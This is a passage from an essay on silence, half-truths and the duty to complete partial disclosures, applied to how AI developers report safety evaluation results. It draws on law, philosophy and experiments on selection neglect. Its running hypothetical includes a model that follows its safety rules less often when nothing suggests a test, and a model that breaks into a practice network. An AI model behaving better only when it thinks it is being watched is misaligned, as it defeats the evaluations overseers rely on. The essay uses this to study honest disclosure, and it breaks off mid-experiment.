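# Silence, half-truths and the duty to complete a partial account of AI risk

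## What separates silence, a half-truth and a lie?

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because it leaves out a fact the audience needs to understand it correctly. Moral philosophy and law share the principle that saying nothing wrongs a person only if one owed that person the information, but anyone who chooses to speak must not leave a false overall picture. *Doing Things With Half-Truths* (Azmat, 2025) describes the legal version, in which contract and tort law impose no freestanding duty to disclose, but a person who shares some information must reveal more if the part shared would mislead on its own. The principle matters for AI companies because they decide much of what outsiders learn about the dangers of their products.

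Suppose an AI company runs six safety evaluations on a new model before releasing it. Each one tests whether the model can do something dangerous, or tends to. Four results are reassuring and two are worrying. In one of the worrying evaluations, the model broke into a practice computer network with little help. In the other, it followed its safety rules less often when nothing in the setting suggested a test. The company can publish nothing, publish the four reassuring results without mentioning the other two, publish all six, or announce that all six were reassuring.

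Publishing nothing is pure silence if nobody has reason to read anything into it. The law firm Severson & Werson, summarizing a ruling on American securities law, similarly describes a "pure omission" as saying nothing in circumstances that give the silence no special significance. Some silences do have a meaning. In *People v. Meza*, a 1987 California case, a prospective juror was convicted of perjury because he kept quiet and did not raise his hand in response to questions, which counted as answering "no". If an AI company had promised to report every worrying result, its readers would likewise take silence to mean that there were none.

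Announcing that all six results were reassuring is a lie if the speaker knows that they weren't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, under which to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it. An omission is therefore never a lie, because a liar has to state something. Nor is a statement the speaker believes is true, however misleading. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary has tried to deceive John but has not lied to him. Some philosophers use the word more broadly and call any statement made in order to deceive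 a lie, even a true one. The narrower definition is more useful here because it distinguishes the company's false announcement from its selective one.

The selective announcement is the half-truth. Its four results are reported accurately, but a reader who sees only good results and no mention of any others will take them for the whole record, which looks different. If the company wrote that it had run six evaluations and was publishing four, it would be making a stated omission, and readers could allow for the missing results, at least roughly.

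The company gives a full account by publishing all six results. It does not have to publish every transcript and every line of code, only what a reader needs to understand the rest of the account correctly.

### Safety evaluations and the people who rely on them

Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous capabilities, including giving useful help with a chemical or biological weapon, and usually report the results at release in a system card (also called a model card or model report). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a standard for such reports, points out that developers cite the results to support important claims about how risky a model is.

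Businesses use those claims to decide whether to build on the model, investors to judge what could go wrong for the company, regulators to consider whether to step in, and members of the public to judge whether the technology is under control. McCaslin and colleagues argue that good reporting protects governments and other outsiders from too much caution as well as too little.

These readers can seldom check what they read. McCaslin and colleagues found that reports often omitted basic details of their methods, that many of the tests were the developers' own and thinly documented, and that developers sometimes changed a published test without clearly explaining how. Some reports gave results only for a model with its safeguards switched on, which can make it look less dangerous than it would be once someone found a way around them. Even a very detailed report may not let an outsider repeat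 the work, because the model version, the test or the supporting software may be private. Developers have good reason to keep some of this private, since certain details could help someone misuse the model. But it leaves a reader of the four results with no equivalent of a house buyer's surveyor, who could discover that there were six.

### Two definitions, and some neighboring ideas

American lawyers usually take their definition of a half-truth from section 529 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs. The section classes a representation "stating the truth as far as it goes" as fraudulent if the speaker knows or believes it is materially misleading because it leaves out additional or qualifying matter. Langevoort discusses the Restatement's own illustration in *Half-truths*. A, who is selling land to B, truthfully warns him that the city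 plans two streets which may take a small part of it, but does not mention a third planned street that would do far more damage.

B could have asked about other streets but did not. Langevoort still thinks the case was rightly decided against A, because the warning fairly clearly implies that these two streets are the only ones. He also notes that the warning is an effective sales technique, since a seller who volunteers bad news about his own land seems trustworthy. The AI company that publishes only good news does not gain trust this way. It would be more like A if it published the four reassuring results and the milder of the two worrying ones.

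In *Lying and Deception* (2010), the philosopher Thomas Carson defines half-truths as true statements that stress the facts favoring one assessment of an issue and ignore or play down the facts favoring another. His definition is broader than the Restatement's, which is based on a missing fact, because it covers selection and emphasis. A company that printed all six results but put the two worrying ones in a footnote could be telling a half-truth in Carson's sense. This report keeps to the missing fact, which is easier to identify than a wrong emphasis.

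Carson also distinguishes half-truths from withholding information, concealing it and putting spin on it. Withholding a fact means not passing it on, while concealing it means taking steps to stop someone from finding out. Both appear in Carson's definition of keeping someone in the dark, which Mahon quotes and criticizes in *Secrets vs. Lies*. Under this definition, you keep a person in the dark if you actively and intentionally prevent him from learning something. You also do so if you fail to inform him when either you know he wants the information and could easily give it, or you hold a position in which people expect you to provide it. A company withholds its two worrying results if it just doesn't report them, and conceals them if it deletes the test logs or makes its outside testers promise not to talk.

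The half-truth differs from pure silence in what the company's words lead people to believe. By a simple count, the silent company is more secretive, since it withholds six results and the half-truth withholds only two. We therefore can't tell which of the four courses the company took just from knowing that it withheld results.

Mahon would draw some of these lines differently. He uses "reticence" for leaving out what is irrelevant to the exchange, as when an airline passenger does not tell the stranger in the next seat about his tumor or his salary, and "keeping a secret" for leaving out what one believes is relevant. He treats concealment as a form of deception. He also resists Carson's claim that withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to provide it. Carson's example is a tax adviser who knows of a valuable exemption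 and does not mention it to her client. In his review of Carson's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon questions whether even a clear expectation proves anything about what the adviser intended. The definitions used here do not require settling that dispute, because the client reasonably takes the adviser's silence to mean that there is nothing more to claim, so it is not pure silence.

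Spin is a matter of interpretation. In *The Ethics of Spin*, Manson describes it as truthful but managed communication, and imagines crime figures in which the total is down 1% and most kinds of crime are down 5% or more, but assaults are up 2%. The government announces that it is winning the war on crime, while the opposition announces that the streets are unsafe and violent crime is rising. People who have the figures can see what each side is doing and discount it. Readers can do the same when a company publishes six results and calls them "a strong safety record with two areas to watch". If the company publishes only four of the results with that kind of gloss, it has added spin to a half-truth, and its readers can no longer correct for either.

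### Why intent is not part of the definition

Section 529 applies only to speakers who know or believe that their words mislead. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, likewise defines deception as, roughly, intentionally causing false beliefs, and distinguishes it from misleading. Both tests identify people who deserve blame or owe damages. The definition of a half-truth used here is meant to identify accounts that need something added, and whether an account needs an addition doesn't depend on the speaker's state of mind. Biggs (2011), writing about New Zealand contract law, similarly says that the omission makes the original statement false and misleading "whether innocent or fraudulent".

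The company's scientists might sincerely believe that the two worrying evaluations were badly designed, and leave them out with no intention of deceiving anyone. Readers would still believe that every test went well, just as they would if someone had chosen the four reported evaluations to mislead them.

The scientists might reply that the model really is safe, so their readers have acquired a true belief. Carson describes a man who is wholly convinced of a claim but knows of serious reasons to doubt it. He solemnly asserts the claim without mentioning those reasons, so that others will think the evidence is strong and unambiguous. In the review, Mahon says the false belief here is about the evidence, whether or not the claim is true, and that seems right. The four-result report likewise misleads people about how the testing went, even if the model never harms anyone. Regulators and investors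 have good reason to care about the testing as well as the model's safety, since they may not share the scientists' low opinion of the two evaluations.

Many people contribute to a system card. McCaslin and colleagues describe in-house teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure. A document produced this way may have no single intention behind it, and if there is one, readers cannot see it.

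Leaving intent out of the definition risks making speakers answerable for every foolish inference an audience might draw. Manson holds that a speaker does not wrong people who draw an implication she never intended. This is plausible as a point about blame, and the scientists may well be blameless until someone shows them the problem, but after that they have something to correct. The definition also covers only missing facts that the audience needs for a correct understanding, so one eccentric reader's mistake does not turn a sound report into a half-truth. Langevoort suggests finding that limit by asking how much candor people may reasonably expect from a particular speaker in a particular setting.

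### The two-part principle

Stated exactly, the principle consists of a rule about silence and a rule about speech.

- **Silence:** saying nothing on a matter wrongs a person only if one owed that person the information.
- **Speech:** anyone who chooses to speak on a matter must not leave a false overall picture of it.

Under the rule about silence, there is no duty to disclose by default, but there can be one in particular cases. A duty to disclose is an obligation to tell someone a fact whether or not one has said anything about it, such as a doctor's obligation to tell a patient the diagnosis. Under the rule about speech, anyone who speaks takes on a duty to complete, which means they must add whatever is needed to keep their words from misleading. A company that has not yet published can avoid this duty by staying silent. Biggs would say that speaking creates no new duty, because a half-truth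 is already a misrepresentation and the ordinary duty not to mislead covers it. Her view and the principle lead to the same conclusion about the four-result report.

The rule about silence and the rule about speech are separate claims, and a person could consistently accept either one alone. A hard bargainer, for example, might accept the first but reject the second. He thinks he owes the other side nothing, and that if he does speak, literal truth is enough because anyone who wants to know more can ask. Langevoort observes that people often defend what they said as technically accurate, and that the accepted norm in contested settlement talks may require no more than that.

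Mahon takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks deception is wrong unless justified, but he argues that withholding relevant information from someone in a conversation also needs a justification, even when nobody is deceived. Someone who agrees with him can fully accept the rule about speech and still think the company has to justify publishing nothing.

An argument for one rule therefore does little to support the other. Evidence that selective reports mislead people does not show that silence is innocent, nor does a good defense of trade secrets excuse publishing only four results out of six. The rules may still depend on each other in practice. Langevoort (2025), who worries that securities law protects corporate silence too much, argues that any presumption in favor of non-disclosure needs robust limits, and gives the half-truth doctrine as the best example of such a limit.

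In *The morality of deception*, Lycan challenges the common view that lying, misleading, concealing, withholding and merely not disclosing fall along one scale, each a little less deceptive and a little less wrong than the one before. He finds no good argument that a plain lie is worse, other things equal, than deceiving by implication. But he thinks the scale has a large, principled break, even though silence can sometimes deceive and can sometimes be wrong for other reasons. Anyone who accepts both rules needs such a break and has to accept an odd-looking result. The company that publishes nothing has wronged nobody, unless it owed someone the results, while the company that publishes four accurate results has done something wrong, even though its readers now know four more true things about the model.

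## When does silence wrong someone?

If a company publishes nothing about its six evaluations, it wrongs someone only if it owed that person the results. Philosophers were arguing about when one person owes another information as early as the second century BC. The Roman statesman Cicero recounts one of their examples in *De Officiis* ("On Duties"), written in 44 BC. An honest merchant has brought grain from Alexandria to Rhodes, where there is a famine and food is extremely expensive. On the voyage he passed other ships carrying grain to the island, so he knows that the price will soon fall, but the Rhodians don't. May he keep quiet and sell at the current price?

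Diogenes of Babylon, a Stoic, thinks the grain merchant may stay silent about the relief that is on its way. A seller must declare any defects the law requires him to declare and must not misrepresent anything, but otherwise he can get the best price he can. This merchant charges no more than his competitors, so Diogenes thinks he has wronged no one. Diogenes's pupil Antipater answers that human beings are born with a duty to serve one another, and that the merchant is concealing from hungry people that relief is coming. Diogenes replies that concealing something is different from not revealing it. He is not concealing the nature of the gods from Antipater just because he isn't revealing it now, even though Antipater would gain more from knowing it than from knowing the price of wheat. When Antipater appeals again to the bonds between human beings, Diogenes asks whether those bonds abolish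 private property. If they do, the merchant should give the grain away rather than sell it.

This last reply is hard to answer. If the merchant may charge for his grain, Antipater has to explain why the merchant must share information about grain for free.

Their other example is a house that only the seller knows is unhealthy, full of vermin and built of timber likely to collapse. Antipater considers the seller's silence worse than refusing to show a traveler the way, because it leads the buyer astray. Diogenes says that nobody forced the buyer to purchase the house, that he could use his own judgment, and that it would be absurd for an auctioneer to shout that he had an unsanitary house for sale.

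Cicero decides both cases for Antipater. He grants that merely keeping quiet is not concealment, but says a person conceals something when he tries, for his own profit, to keep others from finding out what it is in their interest to know. By this definition, Diogenes is not guilty of concealment, because he makes no money from his silence about the gods, but the merchant and the seller of the house are. So would be almost anyone who profits from knowing more than the other side. Roman law enforced part of this standard. The augurs, priests who watched the sky for omens, ordered a man named Claudius to pull down the parts of his house that blocked their view. He sold the house without mentioning the order, and the judge made him cover the buyer's loss.

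Many later writers thought Cicero was too strict about the grain merchant. The French jurist Pothier reported that most authorities on natural law saw the merchant's profit as a fair reward for arriving first and for the risks of the voyage. They added that the Rhodians lacked grain but had money to buy it, so the merchant owed them no charity. Pothier himself found it hard to excuse a seller who knew his goods would lose four-fifths of their value within two days, but he would have left the matter to the seller's conscience.

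### Tobacco and the end of a war

Pothier's discussion appears in a long footnote to the official report of an American case about a buyer who knew more than the seller. On the evening of February 18, 1815, the merchant Hector Organ was bargaining with Francis Girault, a partner in Peter Laidlaw & Co., over 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of tobacco. That night three men returned from the British fleet to New Orleans with news of the treaty that ended the War of 1812. The next morning the brother of one of them, who had a one-third share in the profits of the tobacco deal, told Organ. Soon after sunrise Organ called on Girault, who asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. Organ apparently said nothing, and they closed the sale. At eight o'clock a handbill announced the peace, and the price of tobacco rose by 30 to 50 percent. Laidlaw's firm took the barrels back, and Organ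 sued.

The trial judge told the jury to find for Organ. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), Chief Justice John Marshall held for the Supreme Court that Organ had no duty to volunteer the news. His only reason was that such a duty would be hard to keep within proper limits when both sides had equal access to the information. But he added that neither side may use words or conduct to take unfair advantage of the other, and he sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had done so.

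The lawyers disagreed about what silence means after a direct question. Laidlaw's lawyer said it was equivalent to a false answer. Organ's lawyer said that Girault could just as well have taken it for a yes, and that he gave up any right to an answer by not insisting on one. This is not very convincing, because a seller who thought the answer was yes would probably have found out what the news was before selling. Marshall did not settle the point. Langevoort (2025) notes in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure* that judges and scholars have nevertheless treated the case as an endorsement of *caveat emptor*, "let the buyer beware".

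Marshall worried about where to draw the line. The legal scholar Anthony Kronman (1978), in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts*, offered an economic reason for letting some people keep quiet, based on how they learned what they know. As *Mistake in Contract* summarizes it, people who deliberately search for information have to invest in the search, and they will stop if they must share what they find with others who paid nothing. A mining company would not survey farmland if it had to tell each farmer about the ore before making an offer. Someone who learns a fact by chance has made no such investment, so making him share it does not discourage searching.

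This argument supports Cicero on the house better than it supports Marshall on the tobacco. The owner of the house learned about the vermin by living there, and would have done so whatever the law required. Organ heard his news from a business associate shortly before everyone else in the city could read it, so letting him profit from it gave the public almost nothing. The grain merchant falls in between, since he saw the other ships by chance but on a voyage he had paid for.

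### Trust, questions, promises and statutes

Even people who side with Diogenes accept that some silences are wrong. The most familiar reason is a relationship of trust. Patients and clients stop looking out for themselves because someone else has agreed to do it for them, so that person's silence leaves them worse off than strangers. But the duty covers only people inside the relationship. In *Chiarella v. United States*, a 1980 case about insider trading, the Supreme Court held that silence breaks the main American rule against securities fraud only if the silent party already had an obligation to the other. Its example was a fiduciary, who must act in someone else's interests. Langevoort regrets that the Court later applied the same requirement to what companies tell their investors.

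Frontier developers mostly deal with their customers as ordinary sellers and have no dealings with the rest of the public. Saying that they care about safety does not make them anyone's fiduciary. They come closer to being one if they persuade a government to rely on the developers' own testing instead of sending inspectors, because the government has then stopped looking out for itself, much as a fiduciary's client does.

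Sellers who stay silent can often say that they did not know what the buyer cared about, but not after the buyer has asked. The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code of law, made a seller pay double damages if he denied a flaw when questioned, long before jurists held sellers of land liable for flaws they had merely failed to mention. Still, asking a question does not by itself give anyone a right to the answer. Organ could have told Girault that he would rather not discuss the news, and Girault would then have known to find out for himself before selling. If a journalist asks a frontier developer whether any of its models has broken into a computer network during testing, the company may openly decline to say, but it may not keep quiet in a way that the journalist will reasonably take for a no. The company cannot decline if a regulator with the legal power to demand an answer asks the question.

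Promises create a duty because people plan around them. If a developer has promised to publish the results of every dangerous-capability evaluation, a business may decide not to pay for its own tests. The duty extends only as far as the promise, and a general commitment to transparency does not oblige the developer to publish any particular result. Promises also stop being binding in extreme cases. In Cicero's example, you should not return a sword to its owner if he has gone mad since leaving it with you. Likewise, a developer that promised to publish everything should not publish working instructions for a biological weapon that appear in a test transcript.

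Legislators can create a duty where none of this applies. They can also set limits, which Marshall thought so difficult, by specifying who must report what, to whom and by when. But whatever they leave out stays secret. Langevoort points out that a public company may not have to report bribes it pays to win business, even though investors would want to know, and can hide a sudden fall in sales until its next quarterly or annual report. The statutes that now require safety reports from frontier developers will have gaps too. Cicero conceded that no code could cover every case of suppressed facts, and he left the rest to conscience.

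### A hazard that others cannot see

Grain prices could cost the Rhodians only money, whereas rotten timber could kill the person who bought the house. According to Pothier, Thomas Aquinas let a seller keep quiet about a defect unless it could injure the buyer or the seller was using his silence to charge more than the thing was worth. Pothier thought this too lenient. Modern courts often take a similar view of physical danger. Craswell (2006) notes that product liability law often requires manufacturers to warn of dangers, and Klass (2018), in *The Law of Deception*, gives the example of a homeowner who may have to tell a buyer about termite damage whatever else she has said about the house.

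Kim Lane Scheppele explains such rules by asking what people would agree to if they did not know which side of a secret they would be on. According to the review *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law*, she argues that they would want protection against catastrophic losses. They would require disclosure of deep secrets, which the other person does not suspect exist, but generally not of shallow ones, where the other person knows there is something to find out. They would require disclosure of a shallow secret only if the other person had no fair chance of discovering it.

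*In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) required the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices, to decide how far a manufacturer's duty goes. The company's gasoline tractors had a fuel tank just above and behind the engine. In ordinary use, the engine could heat the fuel to its boiling point, and pressure built up in the tank. If the driver then loosened the cap, hot fuel could shoot into the air and catch fire. In one company test, the geyser rose twenty feet and the tank lost seven gallons. Drivers had good reasons to open the cap, because some older models had no fuel gauge and an overheated tank could make the engine sputter as if it were empty. The evidence covered more than 90 of these incidents. Eleven people suffered burns, many of them severe, and at least one died.

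International Harvester knew about the pattern by 1955. In 1958 it sent its dealers a bulletin, which they generally did not pass on. From 1963 the manuals for new tractors told drivers not to remove the cap while the engine was hot or running, but did not mention geysers. The company did not write to customers until August 1980, when it explained the danger to about 630,000 of them and offered a free cap that would prevent it. The campaign cost about $2.8 million.

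The Commission had to decide what kind of omission this was. It regarded half-truths as deceptive, and gave the example of advertisements for Geritol, a vitamin and iron tonic, which promised relief from tiredness without saying that most tiredness has other causes. It also regarded silence as deceptive when the circumstances imply something false, as when a publisher sells an abridged book without saying so. Offering a product for sale also implies that it is reasonably fit for its intended use. The Commission called everything else a pure omission and declined to treat it as deceptive, even if it leaves a buyer with a mistaken belief. Buyers can be mistaken about anything, and an advertisement that tried to correct every possible error would need so many disclaimers that they would obscure its message. The Commission also thought that sellers usually don't leave such facts out on purpose.

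The Commission put the tractors in this last group. The company had sold about 1.3 million of them, and fewer than one in 100,000 had injured anyone in more than forty years. The Commission concluded that they were reasonably fit for use, so selling them without a warning did not imply anything false.

The silence was still unfair under the Commission's test, which covers any practice that causes consumers substantial injury they could not reasonably have avoided, unless benefits to consumers or competition outweigh it. The burns were substantial, and the Commission had no doubt that preventing them was worth the cost of a warning. The company argued that drivers could have avoided them by leaving the cap alone. The Commission replied that people also have to understand why a precaution matters. One farmer, for example, had been loosening his cap several times a day to stop it hissing. The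 Commission issued no order, because the company had already sent an adequate warning and had stopped making gasoline tractors.

Commissioner Patricia Bailey agreed that the silence was unfair but thought it was also deceptive. She argued that buyers expect a product without a warning to be safe, and that what a sale implies about safety cannot depend on how many people later get burned. The majority answered that accident rates are the best measure of risk when there are decades of data. The disagreement matters for AI because it affects how often a company that sells a model can claim to have said nothing about the model's safety. If Bailey is right, a company that offers a model without a warning has already implied that the model has no serious hidden dangers.

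### Do frontier developers owe the public a warning?

Like International Harvester, a frontier developer creates the risk and holds most of the evidence about it. The public knows generally that AI models can be dangerous, so the results of a particular safety evaluation are usually what Scheppele calls a shallow secret. But she would still require disclosure, because outsiders have far less chance than the developer of discovering those results.

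Kronman's argument does not seem to protect the developer. Safety evaluations are a deliberate and expensive search, but developers make their money by selling the model, not by knowing about its dangers before anyone else does. Still, a company that has to report whatever it finds may decide to look less hard. Roman market officials faced a similar problem in the slave trade, and they held sellers responsible for defects because sellers were supposed to know about them. A duty to warn about AI models would similarly need a duty to test them, or it would reward companies for staying ignorant.

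A developer has good reason not to announce every odd result on the day it appears, because a worrying result may come from a badly designed test, and constant false alarms would teach people to ignore real ones. In the tractor case, the judge who first heard the evidence dated the duty to warn from 1963, eight years after the first reports. By then the company had run its own tests and was facing lawsuits. But new AI models have no forty-year accident record. The FTC said that without one it would judge risk from the best indirect evidence available, and for a new model much of that evidence consists of safety evaluations. If a result holds up when the company repeats the test, the company should warn people and explain its uncertainty about what the result means.

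The company owed every tractor driver a warning, even though nobody could have said in advance which dozen would be hurt. Likewise, a developer may owe a warning even though nobody can say whom its model will harm. A more awkward difference is that the FTC's test is about harm to consumers, and a victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have bought anything from the developer. If the duty comes from creating the hazard, this should not matter morally. A factory that leaks poison into a river owes a warning to the people downstream, whether or not they are customers.

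What those people can do with the warning matters. A farmer who knew about geysers could leave the cap on. An ordinary person who learns that a new model can break into computer networks can do very little, though the people who run those networks can do a lot.

Some warnings could also help attackers. Nobody could do much harm with the news that tractor fuel sometimes erupts, but criminals might use the news that a model is good at breaking into networks. That is a reason to keep the method secret, and perhaps to delay a public warning while defenders repair the weaknesses. It is a poor reason for permanent silence about a model that is already on sale, because attackers can try it. The argument for silence is stronger when an ability is hard to bring out and announcing it would show people that it is worth the effort.

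For these reasons a developer might argue that it should warn only governments. Officials can keep a secret, and they may be able to delay a release or organize repairs. This seems largely right for dangers that individuals cannot avoid themselves. But a warning given to an intermediary may not reach the people in danger. Nothing in the evidence suggested that International Harvester's bulletin to its dealers ever reached a driver. Telling a government is enough only if officials have the power to act on the warning or will pass it on to people who can, and not if the developer's own customers could protect themselves but never hear about the danger.

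On this view, the company with six results owes warnings about both of the worrying ones, if they hold up, but to different people. It should tell security officials and network defenders about the break-in, preferably before release. It should tell the businesses building on the model that it follows its safety rules less often when nothing suggests a test, because they rely on those rules. Publishing nothing would wrong these people, and whether publishing only the good news would wrong them more is a separate question. Nobody needs to be warned about the four reassuring results, so the company can keep those to itself unless a promise, a statute or one of the other grounds requires it to share them.

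## How can true statements leave a false picture?

If the company publishes only its four reassuring results, every sentence it prints is true, but its readers still conclude that all the testing went well. They infer this themselves, through a kind of reasoning that the philosopher Grice first described in detail in *Logic and Conversation* (1975).

Grice starts from the fact that people in a conversation usually share some purpose, and so expect each other to contribute what the exchange needs. Part of this expectation is his maxim of Quantity, that a speaker should be as informative as that purpose requires. In his example, if you are mending a car and need four screws, you expect your helper to hand you four, rather than two or six. Because listeners assume that a speaker is following the maxim, they can work out meanings he has not stated, which Grice called implicatures.

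In one of his examples, two people are planning a trip through France, and one wants to visit a friend on the way. He asks where the friend lives, and his companion answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." That is too vague for planning a route, so he concludes that his companion doesn't know the town. If the companion does know it and would just rather skip the visit, the true answer has misled him.

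A helpful speaker who says no more either knows no more or has nothing relevant to add. When a company reports on its own safety evaluations, readers can rule out ignorance, because the company ran them. A worrying result would be relevant, so if the company mentions none, readers conclude that there was none. Hardly anyone reasons through these steps deliberately, which makes the inference hard to guard against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* describes our recognition of what a speaker means as commonly automatic and effortless.

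Listeners also tend to take what they hear as typical. *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) describes a man who comes home from a weekend in Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker, lost $500 on slot machines and lost $4,000 at blackjack. His wife asks whether he gambled. If he answers that he won $2,000 playing poker, she will probably think that he played only poker and that the weekend went well, when he lost $2,500 overall. A reader who sees four good results likewise assumes that the company ran no other evaluations, and that a fifth would probably have gone the same way. Even if she stops believing that the list is complete, she can still believe that it is typical.

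True statements can also leave a false picture of a single evaluation, because a developer may run the same test many times, get different scores and report only some of them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore ask developers to state the number of runs and give representative statistics, such as the mean and the maximum. But their summary checklist has no item for the total number of evaluations, so a developer that ran six could apparently satisfy the checklist for four of them and leave out the other two.

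Readers assume a partial account is complete only if the gap is not obvious. Grice imagines a teacher whose reference for a philosophy job says only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. The teacher must know more, so the reader concludes that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy. A system card with one result and no explanation would raise similar doubts. Adding three more results and twenty pages of method would remove those doubts even if something important were still missing, so a detailed half-truth can be more misleading than a thin one.

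People with something to hide seem to understand this. Ransom and colleagues asked 96 psychology students what they would say in seven situations like the gambler's. The students told the full truth in 37% of their responses, chose a true but misleading statement in another 37%, dodged the question in 15%, and lied in only 10%. In a later experiment, 76 adults played pirates who had to give an explorer a true hint about where treasure was buried. The most popular hint was uninformative, but players chose misleading hints far more often when they knew the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate. An earlier version of the game showed no such effect, perhaps because players had to work out for themselves how suspicious the explorer would be. If half-truths work because listeners trust the speaker, companies with a reputation for candor are best placed to tell them.

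### How wording strengthens or weakens the inference

A company can encourage readers to take a partial list of results as complete without saying that it is. Under the heading "Safety evaluation results", readers expect to find all the results. "Our safety testing produced the following results" suggests completeness more strongly, because "our safety testing" refers to the testing as a whole. A total such as "4/4 passed" is stronger still, because readers will take the second number for the number of evaluations the company ran. If the company ran more than four, writing that it ran four in all would be a lie, not just a misleading implication.

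Wording can also weaken the inference. Grice says that a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause that shows he is opting out of the usual expectation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all of them do, but the speaker can cancel this by adding "Indeed, all do." In a safety report, "among other results" cancels the suggestion that the list is complete. It does much less to cancel the suggestion that the list is typical, because readers aren't told how the other evaluations went or why the company left them out. They may well assume that the omitted results are much like the four they have seen.

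Stating the omission, as in "We ran six evaluations and report four of them here", is better, but readers still don't know how the company chose the four, which matters a great deal.

### The six evaluations in numbers

Suppose a reader thinks, before seeing any results, that there is a 20% chance the model is dangerous. Suppose each evaluation has a 50% chance of giving a worrying result if the model is dangerous and a 10% chance if it is not. These figures are invented for illustration.

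The calculation is easiest in odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A worrying result is five times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one (0.5 ÷ 0.1), so each worrying result multiplies the odds by 5. Each clean result multiplies them by 5/9 (0.5 ÷ 0.9). It therefore takes almost three clean results to cancel a worrying one.

- A reader who takes the four clean results for the whole set has odds of 0.25 × (5/9)⁴ ≈ 0.024, which is a probability of about 2%.
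- A reader who sees all six results, two of them worrying, has odds of 0.25 × (5/9)⁴ × 5² ≈ 0.60, or about 37%.
- A reader who hears nothing stays at 20%, provided that the silence itself carries no information.

The right estimate is 37%, because it uses all the evidence. The reader's estimate is 17 percentage points too low after silence and 35 points too low after the half-truth, so learning four true things about the model has roughly doubled her error. That could easily change a decision. A regulator who investigates any model with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous would investigate after the full account or after silence, but not after the half-truth.

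A half-truth can leave readers closer to the right estimate than silence would. If only one of the six results had been worrying, the right estimate would be about 6%. A company that published only the five clean results would leave its readers at about 1%, which is closer to 6% than the 20% they started with. But their estimate would still be too low, which suits the company, and a regulator with a threshold of 5% would wrongly leave the model alone.

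Another reader sees the same four results but knows that the company ran six evaluations and that it publishes every clean result and nothing else. She can work out that the other two were worrying, so she also reaches 37%. The four results mislead people only when the selection is hidden from them.

This reader needs to know both the number of evaluations and the company's rule for choosing results. The table shows what a careful reader would estimate from the same four clean results, depending on where the reader thinks they came from.

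| What the reader believes | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| The company ran four evaluations | 2% |
| It ran six and picked four at random | 2% |
| It ran six and published the best four | 8% |
| It ran twenty and published the best four | 20% |
| It ran six and published every clean result and no others | 37% |

If the company publishes its best four results out of six, the two missing results may be clean or worrying, so the reader has to allow for each possibility and ends up at 8%. If it publishes the best four out of twenty, she learns practically nothing, because even a dangerous model would almost certainly produce four clean results in twenty attempts. When a company writes "among other results", readers can't tell which of the last four rows applies.

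The calculation assumes that the evaluations are independent, which real ones seldom are. If the same team ran all of them with the same methods, one blind spot could produce several clean results, which together would be weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. One of the results the company left out makes this worse, because it showed that the model was less obedient when nothing suggested a test. A reader who knew that would give less weight to any clean result that depended on good behavior in an obvious test, and her estimate would probably rise above 37%. The company has therefore withheld both contrary evidence and a reason to doubt the evidence it published.

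### Do people correct for selection?

A reader who knows how the company chose its results can allow for it, but many people judge from the evidence shown without considering how it was chosen. Psychologists and economists call this mistake selection neglect.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested for it at the University of Bonn with a simple task. A computer drew six numbers, each 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150, and participants earned money by estimating the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side the participant had guessed, and numbers from the other side only if needed to make up a minimum of three. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting, so they could work out that, after a guess of "above", any hidden number was below 100 and would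 be 70 on average.

The 74 people in this group did eight such tasks. A comparison group of 38 people did the same tasks with a 70 or a 130 shown in place of each hidden number, so they didn't have to infer it. In one task, the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110. Their average is 130, but the right estimate, including the two hidden numbers, was 110. The median answer was 110 in the comparison group and 120 in the group that had to infer the hidden numbers.

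That task was fairly representative. On a scale where 0 is the correct answer and 1 means ignoring the hidden numbers completely, the selected group's answers were 0.4 to 0.6 higher than the comparison group's. This average combines two kinds of people. About half of the participants used a recognizable method consistently, and 87% of those either got the answer exactly right or ignored the hidden numbers. If readers of a selective safety report divide in the same way, some will correctly allow for what it omits and others will take it at face value, with few in between.

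Enke tested whether people find the correction too hard or never think of making it. When he asked them directly, nearly 80% could say what numbers above or below 100 would average, so the arithmetic was not the main obstacle. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers they were not shown cut average neglect from 0.5 to 0.3 and the median from 0.5 to 0.1. Making the visible numbers harder to average increased neglect, even though the hidden ones were no harder to work out. Most of the people who went wrong had apparently not thought about the hidden numbers at all. Participants who had already done six tasks and seen the correct answers neglected the hidden numbers just as much.

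Enke's information came from a computer, which had nothing to gain by misleading. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026), Farina, Fréchette and colleagues instead used people who did. They recruited 414 undergraduates at Columbia and New York University and assigned each to be a sender or a receiver for 30 rounds. The sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and drew balls from it, each marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn 45% of the balls were A's, compared with 10% in the yellow urn. The sender could show the receiver up to one ball in some sessions and up to three in others, but could not fake them. The number of balls drawn, which the receiver always knew, was either the maximum the sender could show, or 10, or 50. The receiver then stated how likely it was that the urn was red. The sender earned more the higher that number was, and the receiver earned more for accuracy.

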